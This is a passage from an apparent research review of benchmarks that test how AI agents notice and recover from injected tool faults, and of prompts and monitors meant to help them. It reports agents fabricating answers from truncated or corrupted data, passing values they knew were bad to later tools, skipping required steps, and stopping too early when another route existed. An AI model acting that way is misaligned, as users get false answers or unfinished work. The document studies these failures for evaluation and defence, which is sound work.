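With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, conditional recovery under automatic retries was 78% when the call failed before the action took effect and 21% when the action succeeded but its reply was lost. Clean success was about 80% throughout, so it did not reflect this difference.

The measure is undefined for a task the agent always fails. All 240 clean runs of one storage workflow failed, and omitting it without saying so would make the benchmark look easier than it is.

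### Right result, wrong procedure

An agent can also reach the right state without taking the steps the user required. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026; not the Gupta who created ReliabilityBench) tests this with incident reports in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for managing code. The agent has to read certain files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. One score checks only the issue, the report and whether everything else is intact. A stricter score also requires the reading, the verification and a correctly formatted final reply.

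Across 1,879 runs with known outcomes, 318 reached the right state but failed the stricter score. All 318 lacked a valid final reply, and in 311 the agent had also skipped required reading. In one set of 32 clean runs, GPT-4.1 produced the right state every time but passed the stricter score only 17 times. Reporting only "53% success" would wrongly suggest that it could not create the files. Skipping the reading was a fairly minor failure here because the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and report, but it would be serious in a task where the agent had to base its report on the files.

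Newer models complete almost all such tasks. In later tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reached the right state in every recoverable case with a known outcome. Success rates therefore no longer distinguish these models on tasks this small, but extra steps, repeated actions and the honesty of their reports might.

### How far judges agree

Some of these measures come straight from logs, but detection requires somebody to interpret what the agent wrote. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, gives the standard formula:

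```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kraishan first asked the judge to choose among three labels: the agent did not react, it acknowledged a problem, or it noticed something odd and explained it away. The judge's labels matched Kraishan's hand-assigned labels with a kappa of only 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, Kraishan had chosen "acknowledged" and the judge "explained away". Reducing the choice to whether the agent treated the result as a problem raised kappa to 0.69, with 85.9% agreement on 92 trials.

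That agreement rate corresponds to 13 disagreements, the same number that remains after removing the 19. So the simpler label apparently includes "explained away" as detection, and the 58.8% for wrong values probably includes some agents that noticed an oddity and then dismissed it. To measure how often noticing protects the user, an evaluator would have to count those cases separately, which these judges could not do reliably.

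Judges agree much more often when they can compare an answer with the truth. Kaynar and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort the agent's behaviour in 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "drift". The two models chose the same category in 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). When they graded the final answer against the known truth as correct, fabricated or an honest failure, agreement rose to 94% (kappa 0.91). This is a good reason to base headline results on checkable answers, though the grades could still be wrong, since two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

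Separate programs can also miss the same errors. Gupta wrote a second checker with separate code, and it agreed with the original on all 1,879 known outcomes. But both checkers read the same saved observations, so an error in collecting them would have made both wrong.

Kappa can be low even when judges almost always agree, if one label is rare. Suppose two judges each flag two runs out of 100 but choose different ones. They agree on the other 96 runs, but chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so kappa is slightly below zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, one judge model had a kappa of 0.85 on a common kind of violation and −0.02 on a rare one, partly for this reason. Evaluators should report raw agreement and the frequency of each label along with kappa.

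### Untriggered runs and unknown outcomes

Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault never reached the agent. Data from Iannillo and colleagues show why it is unsafe to count such runs as extra clean runs. Under their fault schedule, untriggered runs scored 6.93 out of 10 for task completion and triggered runs scored 2.72. The two groups were not comparable from the start, because the same combinations of task, model and framework scored 7.61 and 8.15 in clean runs.

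Comparing each triggered run with clean runs of the same task and model is safer. Kraishan's 63.3% is an average over all the clean runs, whereas the missing-tool figure covers only the 71% of trials in which that fault fired. This mismatch probably does not explain a loss as large as 23 points, but a smaller loss would need the matched comparison.

When runs crash, their outcomes are unknown, so Gupta calculates the best and worst possible results. In one condition, GPT-4.1 passed the strict score in 67 of the 200 runs with known outcomes (33.5%), and another 16 planned runs had no known outcome. The rate would be 31.0% (67 of 216) if all 16 had failed and 38.4% (83 of 216) if all had passed. This range accounts only for the missing data, and chance variation adds further uncertainty.

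### How much 24 tasks can tell

The 1,920 trials are not 1,920 independent tests, because they repeat the same 24 tasks. If one task contains an easily spotted wrong value, most models will spot it in most runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that accounts for this. With *n* runs, *s* for the score of a run and *m* for the average score, the squared standard error is:

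```
clustered SE² = ordinary SE²
              + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − m)(s_j − m)
                over all ordered pairs of different runs i, j on the same task
```

When two runs of a task both score above average, or both below, the product of their deviations from the average is positive and widens the confidence interval. If runs of the same task were unrelated, these products would roughly cancel out. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

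Kraishan accounted for clustering by recalculating each rate many times on random resamples of the tasks. For wrong values, this gave an interval of 45.7% to 71.2%. Treating the 374 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 53.8% to 63.8%, less than half as wide. Based on the two widths, the 374 runs contain about as much information as 57 independent ones.

Repeating each task more often doesn't solve the problem, because it averages out luck within a task but not the differences between tasks. In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues compared plain retries with retries that carried an idempotency key on 12 workflows, using 20 seeds per workflow for each combination of model and framework. Keys raised conditional recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 6 to 16 points for the gain, but resampling by workflow gave 0 to 24, because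 the gain came almost entirely from the few services that could use keys or otherwise block a repeat.

Even these corrections become unreliable when there are few tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on clustered standard errors can fail in small evaluations, and proposes a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. Gupta warns that resampling six or nine related tasks can produce intervals that are unstable or have zero width. With a fixed budget, an evaluator will usually learn more from new tasks than from more runs of old ones, as long as every task still gets at least two clean runs.

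## Testing recovery when another tool could do the job

When the shop's order-lookup tool becomes permanently unavailable, the agent should use another tool that can supply the total, such as an invoice tool. If there is none, it should stop and say that it can't get the total. An evaluator needs to know whether the agent had an alternative in order to tell a justified stop from giving up too early.

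*Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that 443 of 484 tool failures (91.5%) left the agent at least two admissible ways to recover. An evaluator who accepted only one next call would therefore mark many good recoveries wrong.

Two benchmarks identify the possible routes through each task before any agent runs. ToolMaze lists every valid route, and PlanBench-XL breaks tools only in combinations that leave at least one route open. Chen and colleagues took a similar approach on a smaller scale. They added five tools to their retail environment that provide other ways to get the same data, such as searching for a product by name, and then blocked one of two equivalent tools at random. Under faults, Qwen3-4B completed 31.9% of held-out tasks with the extra tools and 20.1% without them. The gap was only about 3 percentage points on the full set of tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

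### Four shapes of task

ToolMaze's 270 imitation tools cover six fields, including travel, finance and home devices. Among them, Zhu and colleagues defined 126 groups of alternatives. Some groups contain two interchangeable tools, while in others a sequence of tools can replace a single tool or another sequence. A language model assembled tools into graphs, in which an arrow from one tool to the next means that the second needs the first one's output. A program then listed every order of calls that would complete each graph, with every permitted substitution. The 400 tasks come in four shapes, with 100 tasks each:

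| Shape | Alternatives | Average calls | Routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| Single substitution | One tool has a substitute, which may be a short sequence | 5.8 | 2 |
| Parallel sequences | One sequence of tools can replace another | 6.7 | 2 |
| Combined | Several of the above in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

A language model then wrote the user's request. A second model tried to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if the two graphs matched. Without this check, a request could omit a step that the scoring requires.

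The list of routes is complete only for the 126 defined groups, so an agent that found a substitute outside them would get no credit. This is unlikely with simulated tools that look up fixed answers, but it would be a problem for anyone applying the method to live services.

Each task has a clean version and four faulted ones, which makes 2,000 instances. The faults are loud or silent, and transient or permanent.

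A language model generated ToolMaze's silent faults, and its instructions required "OBVIOUS" errors that a reader could detect by common sense or basic logic alone. Examples include a stock count of −5, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, and a confirmed booking with no booking number. The test is fair because the reply itself gives the agent a reason for doubt, but it does not cover believable wrong values, such as a total of $48.50 for an $84.50 order.

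### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Besides the success rate, Zhu and colleagues use two measures:

```
recovery rate   = runs in which the agent recovered
                  ÷ runs in which the fault reached it

cost of a run   = 1 − fewest calls needed ÷ calls made   (task completed)
                = 1                                      (task failed)
                = 0                                      (fault never reached the agent)

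recovery cost   = average cost over all runs
```

The second formula covers the calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run. What counts as recovery depends on the task. The agent can repeat the call after a transient fault, but after a permanent one it has to find another way to do the task, or stop if there isn't one. An agent that gets past the fault but makes a mistake later still counts as having recovered.

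Suppose an evaluator runs a task ten times with a permanent error in the order lookup, and the shortest way to finish from there takes four calls:

| Runs | What the agent did | Recovered | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Switched tools and finished in 4 calls | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | Switched tools and finished in 8 calls | Yes | 0.5 |
| 1 | Switched tools, then made a later mistake | Yes | 1 |
| 3 | Kept calling the broken tool until the run ended | No | 1 |
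| 2 | Never got as far as the lookup | – | 0 |

The agent encountered the fault in eight runs and recovered in five of them, so the recovery rate is 62.5%. The costs add up to 4.5, and dividing by ten gives a recovery cost of 0.45.

Averaging the cost over all ten runs in my example is a mistake, because the two runs that never reached the lookup count as perfect recoveries. The benchmark's average has the same flaw, which changes some comparisons. On the tasks with parallel sequences and a silent permanent fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 16% of runs and had a cost of 0.85, while Qwen3.5-397B recovered in 1.3% but had a lower cost, 0.78. The fault reached Qwen in only about 79 of its 100 runs, and its cost over those runs alone would be about 0.99. The recovery rate doesn't have this problem because it excludes runs the fault never reached.

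### Loud and silent, transient and permanent

Nine models attempted the tasks with a limit of 25 steps. The recovery rates below come from runs in which the prompt warned that tools might fail, which improved every model's overall score. Figures are in per cent:

| Model | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 29.4 |
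| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6 | 38.9 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.4 | 47.9 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.2 | 38.7 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 57.7 | 27.8 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| Average of all nine | 81.4 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 17.6 |

Most agents handled transient faults, which a retry could fix. Average recovery fell by more than half when the fault was permanent, even though error messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed" made this clear. Making the faults silent lowered recovery by 53.8 points for transient faults and 20.5 points for permanent ones.

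Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, so it does not mean that agents notice permanent silent faults more easily. Recovery from loud permanent faults was only 38.1%, so it could not have fallen by another 53.8 points. The two drops are closer in relative terms, with silent faults reducing recovery by 66% when the fault was transient and by 54% when it was permanent.

The recovery rates give a rough estimate of how often agents notice silent faults. If agents that notice a silent fault recover as often as agents that receive an error message, they noticed about 34% of the transient faults (27.7 ÷ 81.4) and 46% of the permanent ones (17.6 ÷ 38.1). The second figure may be higher because a permanently corrupted tool gives the agent more than one chance to see bad data. But agents can also recover by accident, for instance by repeating a call for some other reason,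 so these are not measured detection rates.

Whether a fault is permanent can matter as much as whether it produces an error message. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from silent transient faults slightly more often than from loud permanent ones. Once it noticed an absurd value, it could fix the problem with one more call, but when it learned that a tool was gone, it had to rebuild its plan. A benchmark in which retrying fixed the loud faults but the silent ones were permanent would make the whole difference in recovery look like an effect of the error message. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* avoids this by giving the agent a redundant tool in both cases and changing only whether the main tool returns an error or nothing.

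### Stopping and switching

The 38.1% for loud permanent faults is an average over two different skills. In the linear tasks the agent recovers by stopping, and in the other three shapes it recovers by switching to another route. Here are the rates for four of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Linear (stop) | Single substitution (switch) | Parallel sequences (switch) | Combined (switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
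| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.8 | 72.6 | 41.0 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.8 | 61.1 | 35.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 28.4 | 63.9 | 21.4 | 20.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 20.8 | 70.5 | 33.3 | 30.2 |

These agents were fairly good at replacing one tool, worse at replacing a whole sequence, and poor at stopping. In one linear task, an agent identified its data as permanently corrupted but still passed it to the next tool.

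GPT-5.5 did the reverse. It recovered from 85.7% of the permanent errors in linear tasks but from only 5.2% in tasks with parallel sequences. It could notice faults in the parallel tasks, since it completed 59% of them when the fault was silent and a retry could clear it. The most likely explanation is that it stopped whenever a tool was permanently unavailable, whether or not another route existed. Across all four task shapes, GPT-5.5 completed 37.5% of tasks with loud permanent faults and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.5%, even though GPT-5.5 gave up too soon and Claude Sonnet 4.6 too late.

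(The scoring may be looser than the definitions suggest. One of the paper's illustrations shows a run that halted as a success, although the task had an alternative route.)

The fall from single substitutions to combined tasks is harder to interpret because combined tasks have more branches but are also about twice as long, and more than one tool can fail in each. Even without a fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62% of them, compared with 86% of the linear tasks.

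Other studies find that agents are slow to stop using a broken tool. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had a search tool that kept failing and a backup that never failed. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to the backup, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did not abandon the failing tool. Listing substitutes helps only some of the time. When a notice in the tool result flagged a failure and named the alternatives, the agents in *Outcome Monitors* chose one of them in 48.6% of cases. They called some other tool in 33.5%, retried in 14.0% and made no further call in the rest. Most of these failures allowed more than one way to recover, so the other choices were not necessarily wrong.

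### Does recovery improve with size?

Across the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, clean success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. They conclude that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than basic task completion and may need its own training.

Six models are too few to support a ratio that precise. Three of them are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, and their clean success was nearly the same, at 42.3%, 41.5% and 42.0% of tasks with the standard prompt. The upward slope therefore comes from differences between developers, whose models differ in much more than size. Total size is also a questionable measure, because the 397-billion-parameter model uses only 17 billion parameters for each word it processes, while the 27-billion-parameter model uses all 27 billion.

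The comparison also mixes an easy scale with a hard one. Half of the recovery score comes from silent faults, where most of these models score near the minimum and a better model scores only slightly higher. The data do suggest that a high clean score does not guarantee good recovery. GLM-5.1 had the highest clean success of the six open-weight models but recovered less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro from every kind of fault.

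### PlanBench-XL

In ToolMaze, a failed tool usually has a substitute that does the same job. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind RetryBench, makes substitutes harder to find. Its agents work in a simulated shop with 1,665 tools and cannot see the whole list. They search for tools by describing the information they have or want, and each search returns at most 30 tools.

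In a typical task, the agent receives the identifier of one delivery attempt and must find which account paid for the purchase. One solution takes eight calls, going from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, the return request, the internal review of that return, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment attempt and finally the account. All 327 tasks need at least five calls, and the agent has 100 turns to search, make calls and answer.

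Only 185 of the tools work properly. Each has five unreliable versions, whose descriptions admit that they are outdated, restricted or otherwise not to be trusted. The remaining 555 are replacements for the faulted runs, three for each working tool:

- one returns an error when the agent calls it;
- one returns a useless value without an error, contrary to its description;
- one does something related but different, and its description says so.

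For each task, a program lists all valid routes and looks for a set of tools whose removal leaves one route, or two if it can't get down to one. When a search would have returned one of those tools, the agent receives replacements instead. The same tools are missing for every model. The first two kinds of replacement look like the original until the agent calls them, so an agent can't avoid them by reading carefully.

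This places the fault in the search results, one step earlier than an injection layer, which places it in the tool's reply. All the faults are permanent, so the benchmark tests switching to another tool and never rewards retrying or stopping.

Without replacements, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of tasks correctly, DeepSeek V4 Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. When all three kinds of replacement were mixed and only one route was left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30%.

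### Silent replacements

Liu and colleagues compared the three kinds by keeping the same tools blocked and changing only how the replacements behaved. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were least accurate under silent failures. The surviving routes were identical in every condition, so the difference must come from how the agents responded to the replacements.

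The related-but-different tools rarely misled the models. In the mixed condition, they made up at most 3% of the replacement tools that any model called, and GPT-5.4 and Llama never called one. So when accuracy falls with these tools, the cause is probably the loss of the useful tool, which makes them a rough baseline for the other two kinds.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often agents tried to pass a value from an unreliable tool into a later call. This happened in 11.99% of calls with silent failures, 9.67% with errors and 9.89% with related tools. The gap looks small, probably because the count includes values from the ordinary unreliable tools, which are present in every condition. The contrast was much larger when the researchers traced what agents did with each replacement's reply in the mixed condition. Agents reused the value from a silent failure in 42.2% of cases (55.9% for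 GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama) and never reused an error message.

After an error, however, some agents kept to the same route and searched for tools that could use the output they had failed to get.

The environment rejects any call that contains an unreliable value. A real service might accept the call and return another customer's record, so the benchmark probably understates how far a silent failure can spread.

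The values were seldom believable. The paper's example of a silent failure is a refund status of "tuna". Its sample runs include a payment identifier of −2147483648 and an account number of "aaabbbundefined". GPT-5.4 gave that account number as its final answer immediately after a similar tool had returned an error. An agent could doubt such values without checking a second source. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a broken tool gives no error message, but it is much weaker evidence about subtle falsehoods. Those would probably do more damage, since Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted believable false answers far more often than unrelated ones.

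### How the failed runs ended

The models failed in different ways. In 80.6% of its failed runs with blocked tools, excluding formatting errors, GPT-5.4 said that it could not determine the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures and Llama in 71.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85.1% of its failures.

The way GPT-5.4 ended the task would do the least harm in a real shop, because the customer learns that the answer is missing. It still failed to recover, since there was another way to complete the task and the agent had been told in its prompt that every task had a solution. Deployed agents have no such assurance and may be right to stop, so the result is hard to apply to them.

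Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the surviving route. When the researchers left only the longest route open, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4%. A benchmark that guarantees "at least one route" can therefore be easy or very hard depending on which route it leaves, so evaluators should report both the number of remaining routes and their lengths.

Giving agents more chances to explore did not help much. In one experiment, the environment told agents when their answer was wrong and asked them to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than 5 points, even though no deployed agent would be told that its answer was wrong. Agents failed more often to use the right tools than to find them. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the calls that brought an agent no closer to the answer came after its searches had already returned a working tool that would have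 brought it closer.

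## Using injected faults to test warnings, checks and training

To test a remedy, an evaluator runs the agent on the same tasks with the same faults, once with the remedy and once without. The comparison also has to include runs without faults, because a remedy can make the agent treat correct results as faulty. Only some of the studies below measured this effect.

### Warnings in the prompt

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt. In their broken-calculator experiment of 2024, Sun and colleagues added a disclaimer that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after they added it, for three ways of asking the question:

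| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Command-R+ | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 → 53 | 57 → 76 | 84 → 90 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 46 → 81 | 60 → 84 | 93 → 95 |
| With reasoning and worked examples | 87 → 89 | 71 → 82 | 94 → 94 |

The disclaimer greatly improved GPT-3.5's score, to 81%, but worked examples with no disclaimer raised it slightly more, to 87%. Command-R, the weakest model at arithmetic, scored 16% with the plain prompt and 14% with the disclaimer added.

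All these figures come from runs in which the calculator was wrong, so advice to doubt it was always right. Sun and colleagues also tried a checklist and a confidence score, both of which revealed something about the faults. The checklist covered the sign, the magnitude and the digits, which were exactly what the researchers had altered. They calculated the confidence score from the correct answer. Neither consistently beat the plain disclaimer, but an evaluator who writes a remedy after choosing the faults can easily overstate how well it would work against other faults.

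Zhu and colleagues ran ToolMaze with a standard prompt and with a failure-aware one. These are the success rates before and after the change, in per cent:

| Model | Loud, transient | Loud, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.0 → 42.5 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.0 → 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 → 75.5 | 27.0 → 39.5 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.0 → 25.25 |
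| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.25 → 48.75 | 18.75 → 24.0 | 3.25 → 9.5 | 2.25 → 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 36.5 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.5 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.0 |

Gemini gained 36.5 points on silent transient faults, while MiniMax gained nothing. Besides the warning, the prompt tells the agent to check that fields are present and values are reasonable, mentions that other combinations of tools may work, and allows the agent to stop and report a step it can't complete. The standard prompt only tells the agent to finish every part of the task. Stopping is the correct response to a permanent fault in ToolMaze's linear tasks, so some of the gain on those faults may come from telling the agent what the test rewards. The advice to check that values are reasonable also suits ToolMaze's silent faults, which are deliberately obvious.

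It is unclear whether the failure-aware prompt causes false alarms. Zhu and colleagues list fault-free scores for both prompts, and these differ by at most 3.5 points. But they also state that they used the failure-aware prompt only in faulted runs, so both columns of fault-free scores may come from runs with the same prompt.

Two other studies found much smaller effects. Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what the agent expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for the same model with extended thinking, but either increase could be due to chance. For wrong values alone, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. False alarms did not change, so the instruction did not make the agents more suspicious.

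Kaynar and colleagues told RetryRealistic's agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of faulted runs, with almost no loss of correct answers. Most of the improvement came from faults with an error message:

| Fault | Fabrication before (%) | Fabrication after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | 15 | 6 |
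| Login required | 13 | 7 |
| Network error | 14 | 10 |
| Truncated data | 38 | 40 |

An instruction not to fabricate gives an agent no reason to stop when it adds up half a table, because the agent doesn't treat that as fabrication.

### Why the warnings disagree

None of these studies tried the others' prompts on its own tasks, so any explanation of their disagreement is inference. The wording of the prompts probably matters. ToolMaze's prompt describes what sound data looks like, while Kraishan's line has the agent check whether a result matches its expectation, and an agent often has no expectation about an account balance or a ticket number. The faults also differ, since ToolMaze's are obvious while some of Kraishan's may contradict nothing the agent can see, in which case no prompt could help the agent detect them.

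Task length is another possible explanation, and the one Kraishan favours. Sun and colleagues' models had only one equation and one number to consider, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice a wrong value in the middle of a task while keeping track of a plan. Finally, Kraishan's standard prompt already told agents to keep working if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the extra line added less new information.

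An evaluator could distinguish between these explanations by running both prompts on the same long tasks and injecting some obvious faults and some believable ones that the agent could still refute. If ToolMaze's wording helped only with the obvious faults, the disagreement would more likely be due to the kind of fault.

### Does reasoning help?

Kraishan compared models that reason at length before acting with standard models from the same families, matching them by task and fault. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often (95% interval 5.3 to 14.3). The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.0 for DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek gap could be due to chance.

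Kaynar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they removed step-by-step reasoning, so that agents issued actions directly, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for every model and every fault, including from 38% to 52% for truncated data and from 16% to 28% for malformed output. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so honest failures, in which an agent admits that it lacks the answer, must have fallen from 37.1% to 28.9%.

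Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas Kraishan compared some reasoning with more. Kraishan's ordinary models could still reason in writing between calls, and Kraishan prompted them to work step by step. The reasoning models also had a private reasoning phase of up to 2,048 tokens.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan's judge checked what the agent wrote next for signs that it had noticed a problem. An agent that notices a fault and changes course without saying so counts as having missed it, and the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer, which doesn't depend on how much an agent comments along the way. Differences between sibling models can also have other causes, since developers train them differently. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary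 text, which the harness could not run.

A third experiment supports the idea that some reasoning helps but more adds little. *Outcome Monitors*, discussed below, gave two DeepSeek V4 models up to 8,192 thinking tokens on 80 tasks with silent faults. The number of tasks completed fell from 14 to 13 for the Flash version and rose from 13 to 14 for the Pro version.

### A monitor for the final answer

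If an agent can't be relied on to notice a fault, another program can check its work. Kaynar and colleagues built such a monitor for RetryRealistic. It combines ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents.

During the task, the monitor does nothing until an error appears. It then reviews every step, counting repeated calls and consecutive errors, and can add an instruction to the agent's next turn up to five times per run. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor carries out four checks:

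1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If none appears there, the monitor rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any rejection under check 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
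4. The language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question asked.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer once. In an early version, the language model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model could not verify the answers any better than the agent could, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

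| Outcome in faulted runs (%) | No monitor | Code checks only | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Fabrication | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |

Most of the gain in correct answers came from the two Llama models. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recalculation sometimes rejected correct answers because it did not compute what the task required, such as a total converted to another currency.

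On truncated data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code checks alone did not lower it at all. Suppose a customer has six orders but the tool returns only three, for $84.50, $61.00 and $20.00. The agent reports that the customer has spent $165.50. No error appears, so the monitor does not intervene during the task. Check 3 uses the same incomplete data and also gets $165.50, and check 4 finds that the answer addresses the question. In 224 of 324 truncation runs, the monitor never acted.

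The monitor's instructions also fit the testbed unusually well. They state which errors are worth retrying and which never clear, and RetryRealistic follows the same rules. This advice would be less reliable on a real service, where a locked database may stay locked. The published results cover only runs with injected faults, so they don't show how often the monitor would reject a good answer when every tool worked.

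### Receipts for suspicious results

*Outcome Monitors* checks each tool result as it arrives. Before the test, a program reads records of clean runs and looks for properties that always hold: a field that is always present, a price that is always positive, a status that takes only a few values, one date that never precedes another, or two numbers linked by a fixed formula. It keeps a property only if enough examples support it and none contradicts it. A formula needs at least four examples with three different values. The program found 15,041 properties in 400 clean ToolMaze tasks in under two seconds, without calling a language model. Each task was checked using only properties found in other tasks.

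Suppose the shop charges a flat $4.50 for shipping, so that every total in the clean records equals the item total plus 4.50. A lookup of order 4417 then returns items worth $80.00 and a total of $48.50. The monitor passes on the result unchanged and attaches what the paper calls a receipt, which might read roughly like this:

```
Warning: total is 48.50, expected 84.50 (items + 4.50)
Tools that may help: order_lookup, invoice_lookup
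```

The agent can act on the receipt or ignore it. The monitor doesn't block a call or correct a value.

The main test used 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks, all with silent faults and the failure-aware prompt. Four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without receipts and 90 of 320 (28.1%) with them. MiniMax M3, tested separately, completed 5 of 80 runs without receipts and 20 of 80 with them. Receipts evidently help beyond the standing warning in the prompt, but agents with receipts still failed more than 70% of these runs.

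Further tests removed parts of the receipt. A warning without the list of alternative tools did no better than no receipt, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Replacing the exact description of the problem with a general caution made no detectable difference, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 18 points. At least in ToolMaze, much of the benefit came from telling agents which other tools they could try. The monitor took its list of alternatives from ToolMaze's own tool descriptions. Most real collections of tools have no such list, so someone would have to write one.

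Receipts helped only when the fault was stopping agents from finishing. In a simulated shop where an order had an impossible status, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without receipts and 20 with them. When the payment did not match the items, it completed 35 of 50 either way, though receipts led it to complete nine tasks it had otherwise failed and fail nine it had otherwise completed. On another 80 tasks, receipts raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points. Having a second language model review each call before it ran raised the rate by 3.75 points, which could be chance. The reviewer multiplied the cost by about six, while receipts added 7%.

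The paper also reports a test on unfamiliar faults, which few studies of remedies include. Someone who had not seen the monitor's rules wrote eight faults based on published accounts of real incidents. The monitor caught them about 46% of the time, compared with about 80% for ToolMaze's silent faults. It caught 25 of 30 cases in which a fault broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 in which the damage was inside text. Task completion did not improve. Agents already completed about two thirds of these tasks, and runs in which a corrupted value spread still passed about two thirds of the time.

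These rules can also miss truncation. A list cut from six orders to three still has every field, positive prices and valid dates. It breaks a rule only if the record also contains a separate count that no longer matches.

On clean runs, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, again with some tasks gained and some lost (five each). The monitor wrongly flagged 1.39% of sound results. That rate is low for a test with many faults but could be high for a live service. If one result in 1,000 were silently wrong, then among 100,000 results the monitor would flag about 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,389 sound ones. Only about one warning in 18 would be correct, and agents or their operators might learn to ignore the warnings.

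### How surprising a result is

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including a tool result, so an unlikely result might be a sign of a fault. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, test this at the moment the result arrives. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied lost replies.) They calculate how surprising the result is in two contexts and take the difference:

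```
surprise(result, context) = −log P(result | context) ÷ number of tokens

gap = surprise(result, tool's schema + conversation so far)
      − surprise(result, tool's schema alone)
```

A conversation usually makes a true result easier to predict. If the customer has already mentioned order 4417 and a blue lamp, a record containing both is less surprising, so the gap is negative. The gap was negative for all 53 clean results in the study. A result that contradicts the conversation should raise it.

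The researchers also recorded how likely the model was to take each of its 17 possible next actions, which were 16 tool calls and a reply to the customer. They tested Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks from a simulated shop, with three replacements for an order record:

| Replacement | Surprise under the schema alone rose | Gap rose |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 |
| Payment identifier that belongs to someone else | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
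| False but valid order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

Half of the cases would rise by chance, so neither measure detected the false status. For the payment identifier, the gap rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the 6 where it did not. A program that compared the two strings might do as well with far less computation.

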